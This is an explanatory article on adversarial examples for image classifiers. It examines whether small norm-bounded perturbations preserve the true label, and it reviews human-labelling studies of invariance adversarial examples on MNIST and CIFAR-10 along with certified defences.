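# Do small adversarial perturbations preserve the true label, and what do low-density adversarial examples test instead?

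## What counts as an adversarial example, and what fixes its true label?

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. In the classic case, an attacker changes the pixel values in a photograph of a school bus by amounts that a viewer can hardly see, and an image-recognition network that had labelled the bus correctly now outputs "ostrich". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after making such an image from every sample they tried, on every network they studied. By 2020, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported more than 3,000 papers on the subject in *RobustBench*. Most of this research uses the same scoring rule, under which the attacker may change the input only slightly and the correct answer for the original input remains the correct answer for the changed one.

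That rule is right only if a slight change never turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Whether this holds depends on how slight the change is, and on who or what decides the correct label for an image that no camera took. Many altered images are also unlike anything that occurs naturally, so natural data may not determine a correct label for them.

### Classifiers and the data they learn from

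A classifier is a function, written f, that takes an input x and returns one class from a fixed list. A computer stores an image as a list of d numbers, so every image is a point in a space of d dimensions. Much of the research uses two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, and the perturbation sizes below use that scale unless stated otherwise.

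Theoretical work treats each image and its label y as a random draw from a data distribution D, which determines how often each combination occurs. The density of D at a point is, roughly, the probability in a tiny region around the point divided by the region's volume. The support of D is the part of the space where draws can land. For handwritten digits that part is very small, so choosing all 784 pixel values at random almost always produces static.

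Many researchers make the stronger assumption that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Moving along the manifold slants a digit or thickens its strokes, while moving off it adds marks that no pen makes. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, give an example from EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters in which certain background pixels never vary. Changing one of those pixels, even slightly, produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution D. Such an image is an extreme case of a low-density input, one to which D assigns little or no density.

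### How large is a small change?

Write δ for the perturbation, the list of amounts that the attacker adds to the d values. Two measures of its size, or norms, do most of the work:

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

The first, the l-infinity norm, is the size of the largest change to any single value. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) explains that an attacker under an l-infinity limit may alter every pixel, provided that none changes by more than the limit. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. The perturbation limit, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm, and the norm ball is the set of all inputs within that limit of x. The ball is a solid sphere under the l2 norm and a cube with sides of length 2ε under the l-infinity norm.

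The usual l-infinity limits come from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested networks at 0.3 for MNIST and at 8/255 of the pixel range, or about 0.031, for CIFAR-10. The RobustBench leaderboard adopted the same CIFAR-10 limit, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes it as the most common CIFAR setting.

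The limit of 0.031 applies to each value separately, and an image has thousands of values, so the total change can be large. If all d values move by the full ε, the squares add up to dε², and the l2 length of the change is ε√d. This is 0.031 × 55.4, or about 1.7, for CIFAR-10, and 0.3 × 28, or 8.4, for MNIST. Both distances are large for these datasets. RobustBench's separate l2 leaderboard for CIFAR-10 uses a limit of 0.5. On MNIST, Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, reported a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in the l2 norm (in a comparison without the 1s, many of which look like 7s). An attacker with a limit of 0.3 can therefore move an image almost three times the distance between these two real digits of different classes.

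However, the attacker cannot change that 4 directly into that 9, because at least one pixel differs by the full range from 0 to 1. Goodfellow recommends the l-infinity norm for images partly because it stops the attacker from concentrating the entire change in a few pixels, which could erase a stroke or draw a new one. Under this norm, the closest two digits with different labels, again a 4 and a 9, were 0.76 apart.

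The original argument for the l-infinity norm would justify only a much smaller limit than those used for CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that digital images ordinarily store 8 bits per value and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A smaller change is lost when the image is stored, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to it. But the CIFAR-10 limit is eight such steps, and the MNIST limit is more than seventy-six. For MNIST, where they used 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues argued in a footnote that each pixel amounts to "ink" or "no ink" and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty, which only human readers can confirm. In the first experiments, according to *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), Szegedy and colleagues derived no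 threshold and went by whether the distortion seemed small enough. Mądry and colleagues point out a firm upper bound of 0.5, since an attacker who may move each value by more than that can turn any image into the same uniform grey.

### From a single attack to a score

Goodfellow prefers to define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, a definition that does not mention the size of the perturbation. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) write the corresponding condition as f(x\*) ≠ O(x\*), where f is the classifier and O is a labelling oracle that assigns the true class to any input. In practice, the oracle is usually a panel of people, who may also answer that the image belongs to no class. The condition is general, but checking it requires consulting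 the panel.

The customary definition starts with an image x that the classifier gets right and looks for an x\* inside the norm ball with f(x\*) ≠ f(x). Tramèr and colleagues call the result a sensitivity adversarial example. Their definition uses the oracle's label only for x, which the dataset already supplies, and places no condition on the oracle's label for x\*. Its counterpart, the invariance adversarial example, is an x\* inside the norm ball that the oracle assigns to a different class while the classifier's prediction stays the same. Attack research has overwhelmingly pursued the sensitivity kind. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes the classical work as setting a small upper bound on the change and counting an attack as successful when the prediction changes.

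Robust error extends the customary definition to a score for a whole classifier:

L_ε(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎~D [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + δ) ≠ y } ]

In the formula, the term 1{…} equals 1 when the prediction on the perturbed image differs from y, and 0 otherwise. The maximum equals 1 if that happens anywhere in the norm ball, so one such point is enough to count the image as a failure. E averages over images drawn from D, which gives the robust error. Leaderboards usually report robust accuracy, which is one minus the robust error. Computing either value exactly is intractable in general, as Croce and colleagues note, so researchers use bounds. An attack gives a lower bound on robust error by finding images that fail. A certified defence, which is a model with a proof that its prediction stays constant throughout a norm ball, allows an upper bound. Both bounds use the inherited label y, which is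 the original image's label applied to every perturbed version without checking that it is still correct.

Adversarial training builds the same quantity into learning. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a smooth measure of error, on the training images. Mądry and colleagues instead minimised the largest loss that an attacker could cause within the norm ball. For each training image, they found which direction of change in each pixel would raise the loss, took a small step in that direction, moved the result back into the norm ball if it had left, and repeated these steps (forty times for MNIST). They then trained the network on the resulting image with its inherited label. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack in their tests; the CIFAR-10 figures were 87.3% and 45.8%. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier described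 adversarial training as replacing the human labeller with a heuristic one that "copies labels from nearby points".

### Three candidates for the true label

One way to define the correct class of x + δ is as the label people give it. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, objected that earlier definitions left out the oracle, and required that it assign the same class before and after the change. Human labels seem the natural standard for digits, which exist for people to read, but the standard must specify the viewing conditions. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), showed 38 people perturbed pictures for about a fifteenth of a second. Perturbations designed to mislead networks also shifted the viewers' choices, although they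 were meant to be small enough to leave the class clear to anyone with time to look. The definition is also open to an objection in principle, because people make mistakes and fall for illusions, and their agreement doesn't determine the true class any more than a vote determines whether a number is prime. Goodfellow treats human labels as perhaps the best available approximation to the truth about images, not as its definition.

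A different answer is the most probable class under the data distribution. Take all the draws from D that would look exactly like this image, and ask which label is most frequent among them. In symbols, it is the class y with the largest

p(y | x) = p(x, y) / p(x)

A classifier that always returns this class is called Bayes optimal, and no classifier has a lower error rate on data from D. Stutz and colleagues use this standard to decide whether a perturbation along the manifold has changed an image's label. The standard is undefined outside the support of D, where p(x) is zero, because p(x, y) is also zero for every class and the fraction becomes 0/0. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines its Bayes optimal classifier only on the support. The data distribution does not determine a label for an EMNIST character with one altered background pixel,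 although any reader could label it.

The inherited label always exists and requires no new labelling, but it depends on the attacker's starting image as well as the final one. With a limit above 0.5, the uniform grey image lies in the norm ball of every digit, so it inherits all ten labels and no classifier can match them all. At 0.3, two norm balls meet only if their centres are within 0.6 of each other, and Goodfellow's nearest pair was 0.76 apart. Leaving the 1s aside, inherited labels on those digits therefore do not contradict one another. They may still be wrong, because the nearest image that a person would read as a 9 need not be in the dataset.

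The three candidates agree on ordinary images, except for scrawls that different readers would label differently. An unperturbed image's inherited label is just its dataset label, which people usually supplied. The candidates can disagree on perturbed images inside the norm ball. The table lists some imagined alterations to a handwritten 4.

| Image | Label people give | Most probable class under D | Inherited label |
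|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 as written | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A faint mark on a background pixel that never varies | 4 | Undefined | 4 |
| A grey stroke across the open top | Perhaps 9 | 9, if most natural digits like this are 9s; undefined if there are none | 4 |
| Uniform grey (limits above 0.5 only) | No class | Undefined | 4, and every other digit |

Researchers disagree about how to treat points outside the support of the data distribution. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) requires a ground truth that extends beyond the support, arguing that perturbed images are not regular images. It adds a "nonrelevant" class for points that belong to neither of its two real classes. By contrast, *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) does not count points outside the input domain as adversarial.

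### The assumption and its motive

Robust error is a fair score only if the inherited label is correct everywhere in the norm ball:

O(x + δ) = y whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Szegedy and colleagues stated as fact that a small perturbation "cannot change the object category" of an image. Later authors are more guarded. Croce and colleagues use perturbation limits from earlier papers, chosen so that the true label should stay the same. Elsayed and colleagues say they are assuming that it does. They explain that a perturbed picture is probably no longer a photograph of any natural scene, and that it is "philosophically difficult" to define the real class of an image that is not a picture of a real object.

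Researchers make this assumption so that a computer can score an attack without human labels. Goodfellow explains that researchers want to know how a classifier performs on arbitrary inputs, but the correct labels have to come from people, and asking a person to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Within a limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 permitted settings, so a single norm ball can hold 17^3,072 different images, a number about 3,780 digits long. Robust error depends on all of them. Training raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since a hundred passes of adversarial training over MNIST's 60,000 training images would produce six million new images to label. *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020) explains that limiting the size of the change lets researchers skip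 human labelling if they accept a small amount of error in the labels.

The size of that error depends on ε, and the reason for copying labels favours a larger ε. Goodfellow advises making the limit as large as possible while still preserving classes, so that the test covers as much of the input space as possible. A limit chosen this way is close to the point where classes begin to change. The norm is also a crude way to find that point. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found the same rules in well over fifty defence papers. It notes that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but, for most images, is a large change in any of the usual norms. Conversely, a change of modest norm may alter exactly the part of an image that matters to someone reading it.

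If ε is so large that the true label at x + δ can differ from y, robust error penalises a classifier for correctly changing its answer, as Suggala and colleagues point out. A classifier that still answers y is not penalised, so the score doesn't reveal that ε is too large. Tramèr and colleagues have since used human labellers to show that the true label of MNIST digits can change within the standard limit of 0.3.

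## Can a perturbation within the limit change which digit a person sees?

At a limit of 0.5 per pixel, a perturbation can turn every MNIST digit into the same uniform grey image. A classifier gives that image only one label, which is wrong for images of any other digit. Its robust accuracy at this limit therefore cannot exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11%, however accurately it classifies unperturbed digits.

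Smaller limits leave part of the original digit visible. MNIST digits are white on black, and nearly all their pixel values are close to 0 or 1. To replace one digit with another, the attacker has to erase some strokes and draw others. Under a limit of ε, an erased stroke fades only from 1 to 1 − ε, and a new stroke brightens only from 0 to ε. At 0.3, the old stroke is still more than twice as bright as the new one (0.7 against 0.3). At 0.4, the two are much closer (0.6 against 0.4). Any strokes that both digits share stay at full brightness. We can't tell from these values alone which digit a person will see at 0.4.

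### Asking people to read the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested whether perturbations at both limits change which digit people see. The same five researchers had published a smaller version of the experiment a year earlier. That paper, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), tested the l-infinity norm only at 0.3. They chose MNIST because it was the only dataset on which researchers thought robustness within a norm ball was nearly solved.

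The automated attack never consults a classifier. It starts from a test digit, such as an 8, and searches the training set for digits with other labels. The program may rotate each candidate by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, shear it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. These operations rarely change which digit a person reads, so a tilted 3 is still a 3, but its strokes may now lie almost on top of the strokes of the 8. The program takes a closely matching candidate as its target, t, and moves every pixel towards the target as far as the limit allows:

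x\*ᵢ = xᵢ + min(ε, max(−ε, tᵢ − xᵢ))

A pixel that differs from the target by less than ε takes the target's value, and any other pixel moves towards the target by exactly ε. The researchers also used only the class pairings that had produced convincing images, so a 1, for example, always moved towards a 7 or a 4.

A second attack limits how many pixels change (the l0 norm) but not how much each one changes. It finds a nearby target in the same way and lists the pixels that differ from it by more than 0.5. Many of these differences are irrelevant. Turning an 8 into a 3 requires gaps on the left side of the loops, but the target 3 may also have a longer tail. The program therefore groups the differing pixels into clusters, tries every combination of clusters, and uses a generative network trained to produce images of digits to pick the combination that looks most like the new digit. This halved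 the number of changed pixels on average. Over 1,000 examples, the attack changed a mean of 25.9 of the 784 pixels.

The 2020 paper adds a third method, in which people edited the digits in a pixel editor while staying within the l-infinity limit.

For the labelling, Jacobsen and colleagues drew 100 digits at random from the test set and altered each one with both automated attacks. They showed 40 people a mixture of images, half of them unaltered. If the researchers divided the images evenly among the readers, about ten people read each altered digit. Careless reading cannot explain the results, because readers unanimously labelled 98 of the 100 unaltered digits correctly, and more than 90% of readers got the other two right.

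Tramèr and colleagues count an attack as successful when at least 70% of readers agree on a label other than the original one. They report these rates:

| Attack | Limit | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, automated | 0.3 | 21% |
| l-infinity, by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| l-infinity, automated | 0.4 | 37% |
| l-infinity, by hand | 0.4 | 88% |
| l0, automated | about 26 pixels on average | 55% |

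Two of these figures do not quite fit the 70% rule. Under that rule, Jacobsen and colleagues counted 14 successes in 100 for the l-infinity attack at 0.3 and 48 in 100 for the l0 attack, but their table gives 21% and 55%, the same rates as the later paper. The higher rates probably come from a looser rule they used when testing classifiers, which only requires the readers' most common answer to differ from the original label. Under the 70% rule, readers still saw the original digit in 74 of the l-infinity images and reached no consensus on 12. For the l0 images, those counts were 34 and 18.

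At the standard limit of 0.3, between one in seven and one in four digits got a new label. The samples are small, and for 21 successes in 100 images the 95% confidence interval is about 14% to 30%, so the experiment does not show that hand editing works better than the program at this limit. At 0.4, the gap between 37% and 88% is much too large to be due to chance.

All of these rates are lower bounds on how often the assumption fails. Each success is an image of another class inside the norm ball around a digit, but an attempt can fail even when such an image exists. At 0.4, for about half of all digits, a person with an editor could produce a label change that the program missed. The 26% at 0.3 may also be too low, since it depends on the editors' skill and patience.

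### How classifiers label the same images

A perturbation that changes the label people give an image is a problem for a classifier only if the classifier's prediction stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues tested six classifiers on the images that people had given a new label. One was an undefended network, and two had been adversarially trained, one under the l-infinity norm and the other under the l2 norm. The fourth, Analysis by Synthesis, classifies an image by how well a learned model of each digit can reproduce it. The fifth was a variant that first turns every pixel black or white. The sixth used a sparse Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels. All six agreed with people on 99% of unaltered digits.

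| Classifier | Agreement with people, l0 images | Agreement with people, l-infinity images (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 54% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, l-infinity | 56% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, l2 | 27% | 5% |
| Analysis by Synthesis | 58% | 0% |
| Analysis by Synthesis, black and white | 47% | 0% |
| Sparse Fourier transform | 38% | 0% |

The last column covers 21 successful l-infinity images, so its single 5% entry represents one image. Every other entry in the column is zero, including the undefended network's, so these results cannot show that robust training reduced agreement with people. The l0 results are mixed. The sparse Fourier classifier, designed for robustness under this norm, agreed with people on about nine fewer images than the undefended network did, but Analysis by Synthesis agreed with them slightly more often. Two of the l0 entries come from networks trained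 for a different norm, which were not designed to resist l0 changes.

In the 2020 experiments, the undefended network again scored poorly on the l-infinity images. Tramèr and colleagues nevertheless conclude that defences against sensitivity adversarial examples harm accuracy on invariance adversarial examples. A separate group, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues, found an effect in the same direction in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They tested two networks of identical design on 100 handmade digits from the 2020 study. The ordinary network agreed with the human labels on 80.0% of them, and the network adversarially trained at 0.3 agreed on 57.9%. Accuracy on unaltered digits differed much less, at 99.9% and 96.2% respectively. Several of their scores are not whole percentages although the test set has 100 images, so they may be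 averages. These scores are not comparable with those in the 2019 table, which used different images.

A toy classifier shows how a model can ignore a visible change. It rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing the image to a network. Rounding barely reduces accuracy on MNIST, where pixel values are mostly near 0 or 1 already. It also undoes almost any perturbation smaller than 0.5, since a stroke faded to 0.6 goes back to 1 and a new stroke at 0.4 goes back to 0. By the usual score, this classifier is highly robust. But Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of images that look quite different to a person, such as a 1 and a 4, yet become identical after rounding, so no network that receives only the rounded image could distinguish them.

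### A certified defence at a limit of 0.4

One might suspect that these classifiers were simply not robust enough, and that a stronger guarantee would help. A certified defence has the strongest guarantee available, since no future attack can overturn a valid proof. A common way to construct the proof is to track intervals. Within the limit, each pixel lies between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum w·x + b, so its value can differ from the value for the original image by at most

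ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

Passing such intervals through the remaining layers gives a lowest and a highest possible score for each digit. If the lowest possible score for 4 is above the highest possible score for every other digit, the network classifies every image in the norm ball as a 4. The proof includes no check of what those images look like.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a defence with a proven accuracy of 87% on MNIST at a limit of 0.4. On the handmade images at that limit, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. The two figures are consistent because the proof guarantees that the network keeps the original image's label. People no longer gave that label to 88% of the handmade images, so a network that always keeps its original answer agrees with them on the remaining 12%.

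The proof guarantees many of the errors. If it covers 87 of the editors' 100 original digits, and the label changed on 88 of the 100, then at least 75 digits have both a changed label and a proof that the network's answer stays the same. Extending the proof to more digits would raise the certified score and increase the number of errors.

The paper reports the network's agreement with people on the automated images at 0.4 as 60% in one place and 63% in another. The 63% figure fits the other results. People gave a new label to 37% of these images, so a network that kept every original label would agree with them on the other 63%. The same calculation gives 12% agreement for the handmade images, since people gave a new label to 88% of them. A direct count could still have given 60%, because the proof doesn't cover 13% of test digits and the network may have misread a few images whose label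 had not changed. Both figures are far below the certified 87%.

### Why lowering the limit is only a partial answer

The obvious remedy is a smaller ε. Jacobsen and colleagues do advise researchers to set the limit carefully, but they add that one limit may not suit a whole dataset, because some pairs of digits were easier to turn into each other than others. The later paper traces the difficulty to a mismatch between distance and human judgement, which it defines precisely. A distance is aligned with the labelling oracle O if, for every input x,

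dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x)

Every input of the same class as x must be closer to x than any input of a different class. A distance that breaks this condition for even one x is misaligned.

The l-infinity norm breaks it on ordinary digits. A 4 shifted sideways by a few pixels is about 1.0 away from the original, the largest distance possible, because some pixel goes from blank to full ink. The 9 in Goodfellow's closest pair was only 0.76 away from a 4. The l2 norm fails as well. Jacobsen and colleagues altered a photograph of a tennis ball in two ways: a nearly invisible perturbation measured 24.3, while one that removed the ball and left a strawberry measured 23.2. (Both objects were in the original photograph, so its label was debatable from the start.)

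Under misalignment, any choice of limit ε allows one of two errors. Suppose x₂ belongs to a different class from x and is at least as close to x as x₁, which belongs to the same class as x. If ε is large enough to include x₂, a classifier that gives the same answer throughout the norm ball is wrong at x₂, which is an invariance adversarial example. If ε is too small to include x₂, it also excludes x₁, so robustness within the limit doesn't prevent the classifier from changing its answer at x₁, even though the class is the same. For the 4 above, any limit that included the shifted copy would also include the 9.

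Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance to use instead is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Their proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new input the label of the closest labelled example. Suppose we have an aligned distance and one correctly labelled example of each digit. Because the distance is aligned, any new input whose true class is 4 is closer to the example 4 than to the other nine examples, so the classifier labels it 4. The same argument works for every class, so ten examples are enough to label every possible image of a digit without error.

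Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define an aligned distance that is 0 between two inputs if the classifier assigns them the same class and 1 otherwise. This distance is useful only for repeating the classifier's answers.

The lemma rules out less than it may seem to. Alignment is a global condition, which ranks every 4 that anyone could draw ahead of every 9. Robustness testing needs only a local guarantee. For a given image, let r(x) be the distance to the nearest image with a different true label:

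r(x) = inf { ‖x′ − x‖ : O(x′) ≠ O(x) }

If the limit is below r(x), the inherited label is correct for every image in the norm ball around x. Even a badly misaligned norm can have a large r(x) for most images. At a limit of 0.1, for example, a new stroke reaches only a tenth of full brightness while the old one keeps nine tenths, so probably few people would see a different digit. In the experiments on people, r(x) was 0.3 or less for roughly a quarter of MNIST digits and 0.4 or less for at least 88%. The experiments don't show at what limit the problem disappears, because the researchers tested nothing below 0.3.

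"As hard as" also refers to a perfect solution on all possible images, including those no one would draw. An imperfect distance that ranks most pairs correctly would give a nearest-neighbour classifier that is right most of the time, and it could be much better for testing than a norm on raw pixels. The lemma still shows that changing the norm cannot entirely avoid the labelling problem. Anyone who had a distance that respects true classes everywhere would also know the true classes everywhere, and researchers introduced the norm ball because they lacked that knowledge.

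### Why excessively invariant classifiers score well

Networks that ignore visible strokes can still do well on real digits, which may seem odd. The certified network had a high proven score, and the adversarially trained networks in the 2019 table reached 99% on unaltered digits. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with a toy distribution containing what they call an overly robust feature, which predicts the label in the dataset and is harder to change than the label itself.

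A simplified version with two features shows the mechanism. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y/2, and the oracle assigns the true class according to its sign. The second feature, x₂, equals y in 99% of cases and −y in the rest. The true class does not depend on x₂, although the two are correlated in the data.

An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.6 can push x₁ from 0.5 to −0.1, which changes the true class, but can't change the sign of x₂, which can only fall from 1 to 0.4. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₁, as the oracle does, is always right. Its robust accuracy is still 0%, because the attacker can change its answer on every input and only the label inherited from the original input counts as correct. A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ has a robust accuracy of 99%, but it gives the true class only 1% of the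 time when the attacker changes the sign of x₁ and leaves x₂ alone.

Adversarial training at a limit of 0.6 would favor the second classifier, and ordinary test accuracy would barely reveal the problem, since the two classifiers differ by one percentage point on unaltered data. The rounded pixels of the toy classifier described earlier are a similar case in MNIST. They predict the digit very well, and changing a rounded pixel takes a perturbation of about 0.5, but a perturbation of 0.4 often changes the digit people see.

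If excessive invariance comes from a feature that is too strongly correlated with the label, more varied training data should reduce it. An easy way to add variety is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, such as slightly rotated or shifted digits. Tramèr and colleagues found that data augmentation reduced excessive invariance on MNIST.

The toy distribution also suggests why augmentation alone might not be enough. Suppose new data lowered the agreement between x₂ and y from 99% to 60%. The classifier that uses x₂ would then be only 60% accurate on unaltered inputs, and a researcher would see at once that something was wrong. But its robust accuracy at 0.6 would also be 60%, still far above the 0% of the classifier that is always right. The correct classifier has the higher robust accuracy only if the limit is below 0.5, the distance at which x₁ changes sign.

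### Earlier and later work on invariance

Shortly before the MNIST experiments, some of the same researchers had divided the errors of deep networks into excessive sensitivity to changes that are irrelevant to the task and excessive invariance to changes that matter. To study invariance, where a model changes its answer too little, they used networks that can be run backwards, from internal values to an image. They could then calculate images with altered content and an unchanged prediction without a step-by-step search. That work concerned changes of any size. Jacobsen and colleagues later studied invariance to changes within the norm ball, where the usual defences are claimed to be safe.

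They also gave an example in which geometry determines the true class, so no human has to judge it. The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to say which sphere a point is on. Their classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates. It is right almost every time on randomly drawn test points.

An attacker can exploit the ignored coordinates in two ways. The attacker can start from a point on the outer sphere, then shrink the visible coordinates and enlarge the ignored ones so that the point stays on that sphere. The classifier now computes a short distance and outputs "inner", which makes the point a sensitivity adversarial example. The attacker can also start from a point on the inner sphere and enlarge only the ignored coordinates until the point reaches the outer sphere, which takes an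 l2 change of about 0.7 for a typical point. The classifier still outputs "inner" because the visible coordinates are unchanged, so this point is an invariance adversarial example.

Each attack works on only one of the spheres. A researcher who looked only for changed predictions would find no errors among points from the inner sphere, although the same defect affects both spheres. An extreme case is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No perturbation can change its prediction, but it misclassifies every input that belongs to a different class.

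Researchers have since found that perturbations within the limit can also change the true label in data other than images. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph when an attacker can add or remove links. The experiments use artificial graphs generated by a known random process, so the Bayes optimal classifier can supply the true class instead of human readers. When the attacker could change up to two more links than a node originally had, some allowed perturbation changed the most probable class for 99.4% of the nodes tested. A high rate is expected in that setting because the attacker can replace all of a node's links, but the class also changed for many nodes at the lowest limits tested. The paper uses the term "over-robustness" for a model's tendency to keep its prediction after the true class has changed.

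Rauter and colleagues added invariance adversarial examples with corrected labels to the MNIST training set, using 500 images from the automated attack of 2020. Ten people labelled the images, and the researchers used the most frequent answer as the training label. They also trained on 500 images with labels assigned by the attack program. An ordinary network retrained with the human labels kept 95.0% accuracy on unaltered digits, while one retrained with the program's labels fell to 7.9%, worse than guessing.

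Even with human labels, the order of training mattered. When the researchers retrained an adversarially trained network on the relabelled digits, its agreement with people on the handmade test images rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, but its accuracy on sensitivity adversarial examples fell from 88.9% to 52.1%. Training on both kinds of example at once worked better than retraining in sequence, with 71.0% on the handmade images and 79.0% on the sensitivity adversarial examples.

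The combined method recovered more than half of the agreement lost through adversarial training, but it did not reach the 80.0% of the ordinary network, which had no protection against sensitivity adversarial examples. Some conflict is built into the procedure, because adversarial training at 0.3 pushes the network towards a constant answer throughout each norm ball, and the relabelled digits are images inside such balls for which the answer should be different. The researchers calculated that combined training gives the highest overall accuracy when between 43% and 90% of attacks are invariance attacks. Below that range, ordinary adversarial training does better, and above it the undefended network does.

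These are early results from one small network and one way of generating the examples. Training was also unstable. After 923 rounds, the combined network reached 87% on sensitivity adversarial examples and 76% on the handmade images, but both scores were lower by the end of training. Rauter and colleagues suggest stopping early to keep such gains, though choosing the stopping point by test scores would make the method seem better than it is.

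## Does this happen in colour photographs at the usual limits?

Small perturbations can change the true label of colour photographs too, although the evidence points to a smaller share of images than on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change each colour value by about 3% of its range, against 30% for MNIST, so an attacker can't replace a horse's head with a dog's at full strength. But CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and at that size a horse and a dog may differ only in a few patches of soft shading. Attacks on very robust networks have produced images within the limit in which people see the wrong animal. Attacks on ordinary networks rarely have this effect, even at larger limits.

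### The images that fooled a record-setting network

The most direct evidence comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best adversarially trained network correctly classified 93.68% of clean CIFAR-10 test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks used for the RobustBench rankings. The AutoAttack result was a record at the time. The network misclassified the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack, and the researchers checked how many of those still matched their labels.

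Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images. They worked at their own pace over several days, chose among the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and marked each answer as high or low confidence. Afterwards they labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked images. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not.

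For 39% of the invalid images, or about 284, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The researchers call these images deceptive because they clearly show an object of the wrong class. In one example, a horse now looks like a dog. The remaining invalid images are ambiguous and show no clear object.

On the deceptive images, people and the network both changed their answer to the same new class, but the benchmark still counts the network's answer as an error. This differs from the invariance adversarial examples found on MNIST, where people changed their answer and the classifier did not. The study was very unlikely to find examples of the MNIST kind, because AutoAttack searches only for changed predictions and the researchers showed people only the images on which the network was wrong.

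The validity rule is lenient in that one confident person can make an image valid even if the other two saw something else. It is also harsh, because it ignores the clean version, so a photograph that nobody could read before the attack counts as invalid too. The attack therefore did not remove the original class in every one of the 727 images.

### Why 727 images are not "about 10%"

Bartoldson and colleagues report that the original label no longer suits roughly 10% of the attacked images, but 727 in 10,000 is 7.3%. The larger figure comes from a separate calculation. An average person correctly labelled about 1,675 (64%) of the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified. The researchers added the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly and divided by 10,000, which gave an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% and left 9.54%, or roughly 10%.

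This remainder counts an average person's mistakes, and a person can make a mistake on a valid image. The researchers also report an average of 96.46% with the invalid images left out, which is enough to work out where the mistakes fell:

| Group of test images | Images | Correct, average person | Mistakes, average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network correct under attack (people never saw them) | 7,371 | 7,371 (assumed) | 0 (assumed) |
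| Network fooled, image valid | 1,902 | about 1,574 | about 328 |
| Network fooled, image invalid | 727 | about 101 | about 626 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,046 | 954 |

About a third of the mistakes were on images that the researchers counted as valid. Those images may be hard to read, but at least one other labeller, and often more, could still identify the original class.

People also make mistakes on clean images. On average, their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, and every person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. If those are percentage points, people read about 89% of the clean versions correctly, so they made about 300 mistakes before any attack, and the attack added about 660. If they are relative drops, people made about 400 mistakes on the clean versions, and the attack added about 560. Either way, the attack caused a net loss of roughly 6% of the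 test set, not 10%. The loss is net because people may also have got some attacked images right by luck or after misreading the clean versions.

It is unsurprising that the clean versions caused trouble. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it misclassified about 632 test images without any attack, and all of these are among the 2,629. Many are probably odd or badly cropped photographs that people also find difficult.

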